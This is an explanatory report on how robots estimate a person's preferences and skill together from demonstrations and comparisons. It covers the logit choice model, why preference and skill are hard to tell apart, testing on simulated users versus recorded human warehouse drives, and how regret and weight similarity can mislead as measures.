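# Testing how robots infer human preferences and skill: simulated users and real people

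## What a robot infers about a person, and how the inference works

Robots that work with people often have to estimate what a person wants from what the person does. Engineers can seldom write down everything that matters in a task, so they build robots that learn it from behaviour, such as a route somebody steers or a choice between two motions. Researchers call this reward learning, or inverse reinforcement learning when the robot learns from demonstrations. Many of these methods assume that the person is good at the task. When that assumption is wrong, the robot also has to estimate how well the person can carry out what they want.

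A person steering a robot through a warehouse by remote control sends it across a restricted area and along a poor route. The person may not mind crossing the area, or may want to avoid it but lack the skill to steer around it. The recorded route could be the same either way, but a robot that later drives itself may cross the area in the first case and should avoid it in the second. An unskilled driver might also want help. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) proposes a method that estimates a person's preferences and skill together, and applies it to recorded warehouse drives of this kind.

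A person's objective is what they want from the task, written as a reward function that scores every possible behaviour. The score is usually a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of the behaviour, such as path length or entry into a restricted area. The preference weights, written θ, determine how much each feature counts. Skill, which many papers call "expertise", is how reliably a person's actions serve their own objective, so someone who drives through restricted areas can still be highly skilled if they don't mind entering them.

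The temperature β measures a person's lack of skill as the randomness of their choices. When β is near zero, the person almost always takes the action that is best by their own objective, and when β is very large, they act nearly at random. Many papers instead use the inverse of this quantity, which they call rationality and also write as β. This report always uses β for the temperature, so a higher β means lower skill.

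### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

A robot gets most of its evidence about a person from three kinds of input. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, for instance by steering the robot. In a comparison, the person sees two trajectories (complete courses of motion) and picks one. In a correction, the person intervenes while the robot moves, typically by pushing its arm.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one model covers comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, because each amounts to choosing from a set of options. In a comparison, the person chooses between two trajectories. In a demonstration, they choose from every trajectory they could have produced, and in a correction, from every push they could have given. Rewards are defined over trajectories, so the robot has to convert a push into a trajectory. It smoothly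 bends its original path through the point to which the person pushed it, keeping both ends fixed, and scores the result.

A person giving a demonstration chooses one behavior over many alternatives, rather than over just one as in a comparison. But the robot isn't shown those alternatives, so it has to assume what they were. Jeon and colleagues note that if it assumes the wrong set, it may infer the wrong reward. Suppose the warehouse controls made a cleaner route impossible. A robot that assumes the route was available will attribute its absence to the driver's taste or clumsiness.

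Comparisons are also limited, because they carry no information about a feature on which the two options agree. If both trajectories reach the goal, the robot cannot learn from the answer how much the person cares about reaching it. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how far each kind of input narrows the range of possible weights in a simulated environment. Demonstrations narrowed it most with five inputs of each kind, but comparisons narrowed it most when inputs were unlimited.

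### The choice model

Let Δ be the reward of option A minus the reward of option B, by the person's own objective. The model gives the probability that the person picks A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/β)).

If options A and B are equally good, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by β, and to 88% if it is higher by 2β. The temperature β is therefore the unit in which reward differences are measured. With more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to exp(reward/β).

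Economists call this the logit model. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) traces it to Luce (1959) and McFadden (1974). In one standard justification the paper describes, the person perceives each option's value with a random error, drawn from a particular bell-like distribution, and chooses whichever option looks best. Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula for a person who settles for a good-enough option and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible.

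Under the formula, errors at a given temperature depend only on how close the options are in reward, so a frequent error must be one that loses little reward. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), an economics paper on testing models of random choice, points out that people also choose erratically when the comparison is difficult. Similarly, a tight corner beside a restricted area is hard to take cleanly however much the driver cares about avoiding the area, and a robot that uses one temperature for the whole drive may mistake the difficulty of the corner for indifference to the area.

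### From single choices to whole routes

A drive is a long series of choices, each affecting those that follow, so a left turn has to be judged by where it leads. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues handle this with a maximum-entropy policy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. This one maximises expected reward plus β times the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. At β = 0, only reward matters and the person always acts optimally. As β grows, the probabilities become more even.

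Computing the policy takes two quantities, which depend on each other:

Q(s, a) = reward of action a in state s + γ × expected V(next state)

V(s) = β × log of the sum, over all available actions a, of exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Q is the long-run value of taking an action now. V is the value of being in a state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The computer starts from a guess and applies the two equations in turn until the numbers settle. The probability of an action is then

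P(a in s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

With two available actions, this is the choice model above, with the difference in Q as Δ. The probability of a whole route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. One bad turn is therefore evidence against the person being highly skilled, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much worse the turn was than the best available one under the weights being considered.

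That dependence is why the robot has to update its beliefs about θ and β together. It starts with a belief b(θ, β), a probability for every combination of weights and temperature. After observing a route ξ it applies Bayes' rule:

new b(θ, β) = P(ξ given θ, β) × old b(θ, β) / (sum of the same product over all combinations).

In the simpler of their two versions, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues give the robot a finite list of combinations, called the hypothesis set, and the sum runs over that list. The robot can also update its belief after each action, starting from the belief it held after the previous one. *Incremental Estimation of Users' Expertise Level*, by Carreno-Medrano, Dahiya and colleagues, had already used this step-by-step update to estimate skill alone, on a task whose objective the robot knew.

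This inference assumes that the robot knows the features and where each action leads, and that the person's weights and skill stay constant during the task.

### Why preference and skill are hard to separate

Multiplying all the weights and β by ten leaves every choice probability unchanged, because every reward difference Δ also grows tenfold and Δ/β stays the same. The probabilities of whole routes don't change either, because Q and V grow by the same factor. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) prove this for competitive games in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* and explain that a careful player with little at stake behaves just like a careless player with a lot at stake.

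Behaviour alone therefore determines only the ratio θ/β. To make β meaningful, the researcher has to normalise the weights, for example by making them sum to one. The usual alternative is to set β to 1 and leave the size of the weights free. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) describes the corresponding options in economics, where analysts fix either the scale of the random error or one of the coefficients. When β is set to 1, an erratic driver appears to care little about everything. Both conventions give the same trade-offs. For example, the extra distance a person would accept to avoid a restricted area is a ratio of two weights, so the common factor cancels.

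Even after normalising the weights, a robot cannot always separate a driver's preferences from their skill. Suppose only two features matter, a short path and staying out of the restricted area, with weights w and 1 − w. One driver has w = 0.6 and β = 0.1, so she cares about both features and steers precisely. Another has w = 1 and β = 0.5, so he is indifferent to the area and steers badly. Compared with the long way round, a shortcut through the area scores one unit better on path length and one unit worse on staying out, a feature difference of (1, −1). For her, Δ = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so Δ/β = 0.2/0.1 = 2. For him, Δ = 1, so Δ/β = 1/0.5 = 2. Both therefore take the shortcut 88% of the time, and observing more choices of this kind would not help the robot tell them apart.

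Now offer a route that is shorter and also stays out of the area, a difference of (1, 1).

| Driver | Weights | β | Picks the option with difference (1, −1) | Picks the option with difference (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful about the area, skilled | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.1 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| Indifferent to the area, unskilled | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 88% | 88% |

Because the weights sum to one, Δ is 1 on the second choice whatever w is, so any mistakes there reveal β directly. Once β is known, the first choice reveals w. Virk and colleagues state that, in general, their games require feature differences that vary enough to test every direction in which the weights could differ, and behaviour that is not uniformly random.

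Even with varied situations, the robot can learn only as fast as the data come in. Suppose it starts out undecided between these two drivers and sees ten correct choices in a row on the (1, 1) problem. Its belief in the skilled driver rises to only 78%, because the unskilled one would also make ten correct choices in a row about 28% of the time. A single wrong choice then cuts that belief to roughly 0.1%. Such a large drop, after what may be just a slip of the hand, is warranted only if people err the way the formula predicts.

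If a robot considers the two drivers equally likely and reports the average, it gives w = 0.8 and β = 0.3, which describes neither driver. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues found a split belief like this for one of their warehouse users.

The choice of normalisation can change which person looks more skilled. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues make the absolute weights sum to one, while *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to ask, scales the weight vector to length one. For example, if one driver has θ/β = (3, 3) and another has (5, 0), the first normalisation gives temperatures β of 0.17 and 0.20, so the first driver looks more skilled. The second gives 0.24 and 0.20, which reverses the order even though neither driver's behaviour has changed. Comparing β between people whose weights differ is therefore unreliable even within a single data set, and more so between papers.

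Some ambiguity would remain even if the robot knew β exactly. Adding the same constant to every option's reward changes no choice, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a wider family of reward functions that produce identical behaviour in a given environment. Limiting the reward to a short list of features rules out many of them. But Larian and colleagues show that unlimited feedback in one environment can still leave several sets of weights possible, and that adding a second environment with a different layout or dynamics can eliminate some of them.

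Variety cannot fix one version of the problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have had no attention to spare for it. To represent this, the paper in effect gives each feature its own temperature. The predictions then depend only on each weight divided by its temperature, so demonstrations cannot distinguish a weight of zero from a very high temperature. The robot therefore has to ask, which it does by naming the neglected feature and requesting new demonstrations that attend to it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) identifies the same problem but has the robot ask the person to make comparisons instead. Both methods assume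 that a question changes what people attend to without changing what they want.

### Simulated users, real people and ground truth

To test whether any of these methods recovers the right answer, researchers compare its estimate with the correct value, called the ground truth. A simulated user always has a ground truth, because it is a program that produces demonstrations, choices or corrections from an objective and a model of behaviour that the researcher picked. *MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns from several kinds of feedback, simulates users in the usual way. The program computes the best long-run value of each action, then draws actions at random, favouring the better ones to a degree set in advance. Because the researcher chose θ and β, they can subtract these values from the estimates to measure the error.

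Real user data are behaviour or answers recorded from human participants. The robot may be physical or simulated, so recording a person's drive through an on-screen warehouse counts. Nobody set a θ for the participant, so there is none to look up, and a short list of weights may not describe the participant well. People also behave differently from the programs that simulate them. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated robot motions. They often gave different ratings to motions that scored about the same on the task's own reward, whereas a simulated teacher would have rated those motions alike.

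Researchers can recover part of the ground truth by assigning participants preferences to act on. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) do this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* to measure a temperature for each kind of feedback. But the preferences are then the experimenter's, and the study measures how well participants pursue someone else's goal.

If participants keep their own preferences, the remaining way to test the robot's inference is to predict their further choices. The two warehouse drivers show how this test can mislead. A robot that mistook the skilled driver for the unskilled one would predict her choices at the original shortcut exactly as well as a robot that had identified her correctly. But if the shortcut saves only half as much distance, her own weights favour the long way round, by 0.4 to 0.3, and the mistaken robot would drive through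 the restricted area.

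## Tests on simulated users

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues tested their method mainly on simulated drivers, whose true weights and temperature they knew. They could therefore give the robot a false belief about a driver's preferences and measure how much that worsened its estimate of the driver's skill, or the reverse.

### Three hundred inference runs

The simulated drivers steered a robot one cell at a time through five partly random grid environments towards a fixed goal. The environments contained obstacles, roads with a preferred direction, areas to avoid, slow-down areas and areas with heavy traffic. The objective had five features: path length and one for each kind of zone except obstacles.

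The researchers allowed each weight five possible values, which gives 3,124 weight vectors. Pairing each vector with six temperatures would have made nearly 19,000 hypotheses, so they gave the robot a random sample of 5, 10, 15 or 20 weight vectors. They kept all six temperatures: 0.01 and 0.09 for high skill, 0.5 and 1 for medium, and 5 and 10 for low.

For each run, the researchers picked a driver's weights and temperature from the robot's own hypothesis set and computed that driver's maximum-entropy policy. They used the policy to generate 20 episodes, each a drive to the same goal from a random starting cell. The robot began with equal belief in every hypothesis, updated its beliefs from the drives, and reported the average of the hypotheses weighted by its final beliefs. The 300 runs covered every combination of five environments, four sizes of hypothesis set and three skill levels,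 with five repetitions of each.

On the same drives, the researchers compared this joint inference with two robots that each estimated only one quantity. One used a fixed, wrong weight vector and estimated β. The other used a fixed, wrong β from a different skill group and estimated the weights.

### The cost of a wrong assumption

Holding the assumed preferences fixed at the wrong values made the skill estimates worse, most clearly for drivers of high and medium skill. A robot that assumes the wrong preferences counts deliberate choices as mistakes. For example, if it assumes that a driver cares only about distance, it counts every detour around a restricted area as an error, and its estimate of β is too high.

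With low-skill drivers, even joint inference could not distinguish a β of 5 from a β of 10, because drivers at both values act nearly at random. In 100 additional runs on such drivers, with up to 40 drives each, the extra drives improved the joint estimates but not those that assumed the wrong preferences.

Fixing the wrong skill did more damage, raising regret, the paper's measure of how badly the inferred preferences serve the driver, to roughly a hundred times its level under joint inference. The choice model explains why. A driver choosing between two moves takes the one worth 0.2 less in the long run 45% of the time at β = 1, but only about twice in a billion times at β = 0.01. A robot that assumes β = 0.01 will therefore almost rule out the driver's true weights after a single such mistake, and settle on whichever weights in its list make the mistake look intended. If the robot instead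 assumes β = 10 for an expert, it learns too slowly, because it treats good and bad moves as almost equally probable, and even 20 careful drives barely change its belief.

The hundredfold figure comes from an experiment in which the false β was wrong by a factor of at least five, and in some pairings by a factor of a thousand, so it gives little evidence about milder misjudgements of skill.

The paper also computes regret in an unusual way. Regret normally means the value lost, by the person's own objective, when the robot acts on its estimate. The paper's formula instead computes the long-run value V of each grid cell under the true weights and under the estimated weights, using the true β both times, and averages the differences. Those differences can be large even when acting on the estimate would lose nothing. If a goal is ten steps away with no zones in between, a driver who puts a weight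 of 0.6 on distance values the trip at −6, and a robot that estimates the weight at 0.9 values it at −9, yet both would drive the same route. The hundredfold increase therefore shows that a wrong skill assumption badly distorts the robot's valuation of the map, but it doesn't measure how much worse the robot would drive.

Skill took less data to estimate than preferences. Joint inference had placed most drivers in the right skill group after five drives, but estimating the preference weights well took about 15 drives. Regret came close to zero after about ten drives, before the weight estimates had settled, because somewhat different weights can lead to the same behaviour.

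### Drivers missing from the robot's list

In all of those runs, the robot's list included the driver's true weights and temperature. The researchers also tested drivers whose true values were not on the list, using lists of 20 weight vectors. Regret was about six times as high, the average error in β tripled, and the estimated weights were less similar to the true ones.

Some of the increase in the skill error probably comes from how the researchers sampled these drivers. They drew β uniformly from 0.01 to 10, so about 90% of the excluded drivers had a β above 1, compared with a third of the drivers on the list. High temperatures are harder to tell apart, and errors in β are naturally larger when β is large. This imbalance does not explain the rise in regret, because joint inference produced regret near zero for low-skill drivers in the main runs.

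The closer the listed weights were to the driver's, the more accurate the estimated weights were (a correlation of 0.57) and the smaller the error in β was (−0.45). Longer lists, of up to 100 weight vectors, slightly reduced regret for drivers whose weights were not on the list and slightly increased it for drivers whose weights were. Real people are unlikely to match an entry exactly, which favours longer lists.

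The paper's other method, which the researchers call optimisation-based, starts from random values of θ and β instead of using a list of weight vectors. It repeatedly proposes small changes to these values. It always accepts a change that makes the observed drives more probable and sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable, then averages the values it has visited. The researchers compared this method with the one that uses a list, giving the latter 20 weight vectors and testing both on 100 new drivers.

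| | Fixed list | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight similarity after 40 drives | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Error in β after 40 drives (optimisation = 1) | about 1.5 | 1 |
| Regret after 40 drives (optimisation = 1) | about 2.5 | 1 |
| Computing time (fixed list = 1) | 1 | about 4 |

The optimisation needed about 20 drives before it matched or beat the list on every measure. It is slower because it recomputes the driver's policy up to 1,000 times during its search, whereas the list method computes one policy per hypothesis and reuses it. The test behind the accuracy figures favoured the optimisation, since the true weights were never on the list. The researchers went back to the list when they later worked with human recordings, where they had only one drive per person.

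Skilled drivers reach the goal in fewer steps, so each drive contains less evidence. The optimisation tended to have higher regret for them, even though their β was easier to estimate.

### How to score an estimate

The two methods scored almost the same on weight similarity, 0.88 and 0.90, but one had 2.5 times the regret of the other. A method can therefore look better or worse depending on which measure a researcher reports.

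Weight similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the true weights θ and the estimate θ̂:

similarity = (θ · θ̂) / (length of θ × length of θ̂)

The similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. (Carreno-Medrano and colleagues print a version that subtracts the ratio from one and squares the lengths. Their text treats 1 as the best score, but that version would not give 1 for a perfect match.) When all weights are positive, even poor estimates score well. Two vectors drawn at random from the paper's 3,124 have an average similarity of about 0.7, so 0.88 is less impressive than it seems.

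*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews the measures that researchers use in human-robot interaction, including weight similarity and measures based on reward. For the reward-based measures, the robot plans the best trajectory for its estimated weights, and the researcher scores that trajectory with the true weights. Relative reward is this score divided by the best possible score under the true weights, or the inverse if the scores are negative. Regret is the best possible score minus the robot's score.

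A researcher can also check how well the estimate predicts a person's choices between pairs of trajectories. Prediction accuracy is the share of choices the robot predicts correctly. Log-likelihood also reflects the robot's confidence, so a robot that gave the chosen option a probability of 90% scores better than one that gave it 60%. Neither measure needs ground truth, but, as with the two warehouse drivers, the result depends on which pairs the researcher includes.

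Wilde and Alonso-Mora use a small example to show how the other measures can mislead. A robot drives at constant speed along paths made of arcs and straight lines. The user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A is (0.4, 0.6) and estimate B is (0.6, 0.4). The robot has two tasks, which differ only in where the goal is.

| Estimate | Weight similarity | Relative reward, task 1 | Regret, task 1 | Relative reward, task 2 | Regret, task 2 |
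|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 1 | 0 |

The two estimates score equally well on weight similarity, but A is clearly better on task 1 and B is perfect on task 2. (The paper prints B's relative reward on task 2 as ".1", evidently a misprint for 1, since the regret is 0.) A researcher who tested only on task 1 would have picked A, which does worse on task 2.

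The paper also proves two worst-case theorems. According to one, the reward lost can be arbitrarily large however close the weight similarity is to 1, as long as it isn't exactly 1. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the estimate is (0.51, 0.49), a similarity of 0.9998. Route P is 500 units worse than route Q on the first feature and 520 units better on the second. P is better overall by 10 under the true weights but worse by 0.2 under the estimate, so the robot takes Q and loses 10. With feature differences a hundred times as large, it would lose 1,000.

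The example also shows what the theorem depends on. Write φ(best) and φ(robot) for the features of the truly best route and of the route the robot takes. The robot's route must be at least as good by the robot's own estimate, so θ̂ · (φ(best) − φ(robot)) cannot be positive. It follows that

regret = θ · (φ(best) − φ(robot)) ≤ (θ − θ̂) · (φ(best) − φ(robot)).

The loss is thus at most the size of the weight error times the size of the feature difference. With normalised weights, it can grow without limit only if the feature values can. In a warehouse of fixed size, a sufficiently accurate estimate of the weights guarantees a small loss, but the accuracy required depends on the warehouse.

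The other theorem shows that even if a robot collects nearly all the available reward in the situation it trained on, there will be test situations where its relative reward can fall as low as zero. In an extreme case, the training warehouse has no restricted area, so the robot drives the best route there whatever weight it gives restricted areas.

To find out how common such failures are, Wilde and Alonso-Mora simulated a mobile robot moving around people, a car in traffic, and an arm serving drinks. They drew 100 random weight vectors at a time and treated each vector as a possible estimate of every sampled user's weights. The average Pearson correlation between weight similarity and relative reward was only 0.41 for the mobile robot and 0.45 for both the car and the arm. The correlation ranged from −0.39 to 0.96 in individual cases. For one user of the mobile robot, estimates with a similarity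 of about 0.95 produced less than a quarter of the available reward, on a scale normalised for that case.

Relative reward in one situation also correlated weakly with relative reward in another for the mobile robot (0.44) and the car (0.48), but strongly for the drinks arm (0.80). These estimates were random, whereas a learning algorithm's estimates would mostly be fairly accurate, so the correlations do not show how the measures would rank two competent algorithms. They do justify testing on several situations and reporting reward as well as weights. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues reported both kinds of measure, but computed them in the environment where the robot had watched the driver.

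### When the simulated user matches the robot's model

Even a good measure can only compare the estimate with the simulated driver that the researchers built. In the 300 runs, the simulated drivers followed the maximum-entropy policy, and the robot inferred their weights and temperature by assuming the same policy, features and map. The runs can reveal a programming error or show that 20 drives contain enough information to recover five weights, but they cannot show that people make mistakes in the way the policy predicts, because the researchers built that assumption into the simulated drivers.

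The circularity also gave joint inference an advantage over the handicapped robots. When researchers draw simulated drivers from the robot's starting belief and make them behave exactly as the robot expects, a standard result of Bayesian statistics applies: no estimate based on the same drives has a smaller expected squared error than the average of the robot's updated belief. The 300 runs came close to these conditions, while the handicapped robots could not reach the correct answer. The comparison therefore measures how much harm a false assumption does. It does not show whether joint inference would beat a simpler robot, such as one that assumes everyone has medium skill, when the drivers are people who fit neither model.

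Changing what the robot knows about the simulated user can change which algorithm performs best. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) compared their own method, which uses a neural network to learn a reward, with two methods that build the reward from features. Ten simulated users taught a real robot arm three tasks, such as carrying a cup upright to a goal. When the robot knew every feature that mattered to the user, the neural network did no better than the feature-based methods, and on the cup task it had higher regret than both. When the robot lacked one of the two relevant features, the neural network had the lowest regret on the cup task and on a task that involved avoiding a laptop. When the robot lacked both, the neural network had the lowest regret on all three tasks, a reversal that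 would not appear in tests where the robot always has the right features.

The amount of noise in a simulated user's choices can matter as much as the features. In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to identify a simulated user's preferences about how a robot sets a table, such as whether it should leave cupboards open. Each network saw ten choices between pairs of trajectories and had to get three preferences right at once. One network, trained and tested at a temperature of 0.1, succeeded 65% of the time. When tested on noisier choices, at a temperature of 1, which they call typical, the same network succeeded 22% of the time.

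A network that Narcomey and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1 reached only 13% on the same test, even though its training data were as noisy as the test data. It apparently learned less from the noisier choices. All the noise in these tests followed the choice model, so training and test data could differ only in the amount of noise.

### Simulated users with built-in faults

Researchers can avoid the circularity of testing a robot on users who follow its own model by simulating a user who departs from that model in a known way. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, generated demonstrations from several kinds of irrational planner. They inferred the rewards twice, once with the correct model of the irrationality and once with the standard choice model. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did, and some kinds of irrationality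 improved it when the robot knew about them.

One simulated user plans only a few steps ahead. In a small grid world, it goes to a modest reward nearby because a larger one is beyond its planning range. A robot that assumes the user plans far ahead infers that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the distant one. More demonstrations from the same position would strengthen this mistaken conclusion.

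*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known benchmark with faulty simulated users. It has six simulated teachers and tests algorithms that learn from comparisons. A teacher compares two short clips of a robot and picks the better one using a reward function hidden from the algorithm. The algorithm fits a neural network to these choices and trains the robot to maximise the reward that the network predicts.

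| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the choice model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Finds the better clip, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Myopic | Gives each moment 0.9 times the weight of the moment after it |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if neither clip earns a minimum reward |
| Equal | Calls the clips equally good if their rewards are close |

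The myopic teacher gives an event ten steps before the end of the clip only 35% as much weight as one at the end. Every teacher except the oracle has a single fault, so that a drop in performance can be traced to that fault.

Lee and colleagues ran two algorithms on four tasks, two with walking robots and two with a robot arm that handles objects. They scored the arm by its success rate and the walking robots by their final reward, divided by the reward they earned when trained on the true reward function. Both algorithms often did badly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle. When a teacher declares a tie, the robot can learn that two rewards are close, which it could not learn from a forced choice.

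The mistake teacher violates the choice model in a way that the stochastic teacher does not. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 10, the model predicts about one wrong answer in 22,000, while the mistake teacher gives one in ten. A robot that assumes the model is correct will treat each of those mistakes as strong evidence about the reward. Lee and colleagues' algorithms make this assumption, and softening the recorded answers, a standard remedy, did not help.

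Other researchers have adopted these teachers. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable preferences, takes its definitions of them from B-Pref. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) proposes another robust method and cites earlier findings that 10% of wrong answers can do significant damage. It also cites a disagreement rate of around 25% between human labellers, which might mean that 10% is too lenient, depending on whether the labellers made mistakes or had different preferences. Two people with the same objective who each make mistakes independently 15% of the time would disagree on about a quarter of the pairs, but so might two people who never make mistakes and want different things. A simulated teacher with one fixed reward function and a higher error rate reproduces only the first case.

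Real mistakes may also depend on what the clips show. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces simulated teachers whose errors depend on features of the trajectories. One of them errs more often when two trajectories look alike. Algorithms that assume uniform noise often have trouble detecting such errors. Errors that depend on a feature the person cares about can also bias the estimate. For instance, if a teacher tends to overlook restricted areas whenever the robot moves fast, the estimate of how much the teacher cares about those areas will be too low, and collecting more such answers will not correct it.

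Simulating only random mistakes also leaves out cases in which the robot is wrong about the options a person had, as with the warehouse controls that ruled out a cleaner route. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a worst case in which the person picks the best option they had, but the robot believes it was the worst of all possible options and learns the opposite of the true reward. The paper finds that some wrong assumptions about the options do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure could choose a safer assumption.

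No set of simulated faults will cover everything people do, so it matters whether small gaps in the model of the person cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small bias in behaviour can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong if an adversary designs it to. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. In that case, even a modest improvement in the simulated user is useful, and researchers can look for one by fitting the simulation to recorded behaviour, as some have done to model when people intervene.

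B-Pref's teachers are of limited use for testing estimates of skill because they only watch and judge, and never have to carry out a movement themselves. Their faults also stay the same, whereas a person learning to steer a robot improves with practice. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' simulated drivers do make errors at the controls, but their skill is constant too. The same β applies to every cell of the map, so the tests don't include a driver who is precise on open floor but clumsy in tight corners.

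## Applying the methods to recorded human demonstrations

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also applied their method to drives by real people. Blidaru, Smith and Kulić had recorded those drives for *Assessing user specifications for robot task planning*, a study of how well untrained people can write rules for a warehouse robot.

### Eight students and their rules

Blidaru and colleagues gave eight university students the floor plan of a simulated warehouse. It had a central lobby with many pedestrians, two side hallways for machines only, storage areas, and a laboratory closed to robots. A robot would have to travel from any of three starting points to any of three end points. The students drew two kinds of rule on the map: no-go zones, which closed areas to the robot, and roads, which encouraged the robot to follow them in the permitted direction. Once satisfied with their rules, the students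 used a game controller to drive a simulated robot from one of the starting points to one of the end points. Each student drove once, after a short practice in a simpler environment.

The same instructions led to very different rules. The students drew 23 zones and roads on average, with a standard deviation of 11, and covered about 53% of the map. Blidaru and colleagues measured the percentage by which the rules lengthened the robot's shortest route. One student's rules left the robot with no permitted route for some trips, and the other seven students' rules lengthened the routes by 17% on average. The students also judged their own work poorly. The three whose rules added the least distance rated themselves 7.3 on average, while those whose rules added more rated themselves 8.8.

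These drawings are weak evidence of what the students wanted when they drove. A student might have closed a useful corridor in the drawing without realising it, so driving through it later was not necessarily a steering error. The students had also written the rules for a robot that would drive itself, and the published procedure includes no instruction to follow them when driving. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020) later treated such drawings as a first draft, which the robot improves by asking the user about their preferences.

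### Turning a drive into an estimate

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues could use six of the eight recordings. They laid a grid over the warehouse and turned each drive into a series of moves between cells, to compute Q and V as they had for simulated drivers. The conversion discards some evidence of skill, since a driver who wobbles inside a cell leaves the same record as one who drives straight. If a grid allows only moves along rows and columns, it also turns a smooth diagonal into a staircase as long as the route around the corner, so cutting the corner no longer looks shorter.

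The objective had three features, one for path length, one for road rules and one for no-go zones. Each driver had drawn their own no-go zones, so each had a different map. A driver who had closed half the warehouse had far more chances to break a rule than one who had closed a single room.

The robot considered 95 combinations of weights and temperature and updated its belief after every move. The drive by user 01 had 148 steps, enough for small differences to add up. If one combination gives every move a probability 3% higher than another does (say 51.5% instead of 50%), it ends up about 80 times as probable as the other. A single drive can therefore produce a confident belief, but that confidence is justified only if each move is a separate piece of evidence.

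In the simulated runs, the robot needed about 15 drives from different starting cells to estimate the weights well. Each student's drive, even a long one, was a single trip to one end point. The student passed only the junctions along the way, and may never have faced a choice that would show whether they preferred roads or just wanted a short path.

### Two checks in place of ground truth

With no true weights to compare against, the researchers checked their estimates in two ways. They compared each estimated β with how well the person had driven, judged by route length and the number of rules broken. They also computed the route a highly skilled driver would take under the inferred weights and compared it with the recorded route.

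Comparing skill estimates with rule violations assumes that violations show a lack of skill, but a driver may enter a no-go zone because they don't care about avoiding it. An estimate that correctly attributes the entries to indifference, and so rates the driver as skilled, will then look wrong. Path length has the same problem, because a driver may take a longer route on purpose to stay on a road.

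Comparing routes is more useful, but it mainly tests the estimates for skilled drivers. Someone with a low β should drive close to the best route for their own weights, so a large difference is evidence against the estimate. The model predicts a difference for someone with a high β, so a researcher can attribute almost any mismatch to poor steering.

User 01 spent 86 of 148 steps, or 58%, on preferred roads, while the skilled route under the inferred weights used none. The robot may have missed a real preference for roads. But the roads may just have been on the driver's way, since the students' zones and roads covered about half the map on average. A grid also usually has many equally short routes between two points, and a planner that gives roads no weight picks one arbitrarily, so the skilled route may have missed the roads by chance. A second drive, between points where the road was a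 clear detour, would help show whether the driver prefers roads.

Checks like these can show that an estimate is plausible but not that it is accurate, because other combinations of weights and temperature could pass them equally well.

### User 07 and the two-peaked belief

User 07 drove well by the researchers' measures, yet the method rated this driver's skill as low. After the drive, the robot's belief had two peaks, one at β = 0.3 and the other at β = 1. Both put two thirds of the weight on the same feature, but each put the remaining third on a different one of the other two features.

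The averages in the paper fit a belief of about 18% in the skilled explanation and 82% in the unskilled one. This gives an average β of

0.18 × 0.3 + 0.82 × 1 ≈ 0.87.

The averaged weights give some importance to all three features, although each explanation involves only two, so the average describes neither.

Reporting the most probable combination instead of the average would avoid this, but it would underrate user 07's skill even more, because the more probable peak is at β = 1.

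The evidence behind that rating is thin. If the robot began with equal belief in the two explanations, odds of 82 to 18 mean that the drive was about 4.6 times as probable under the unskilled one. Suppose a driver chooses between two moves that differ in long-run value by 1, and this difference is the same under both explanations. The driver would pick the worse move 27% of the time under the unskilled explanation and 3.4% of the time under the skilled one. A single slip therefore multiplies the odds of the unskilled explanation by about 7.8, and each correct choice divides them by about 1.3. One slip and two correct choices would produce odds of roughly 4.5 to 1, so a person who briefly let go of the controller could get the same rating.

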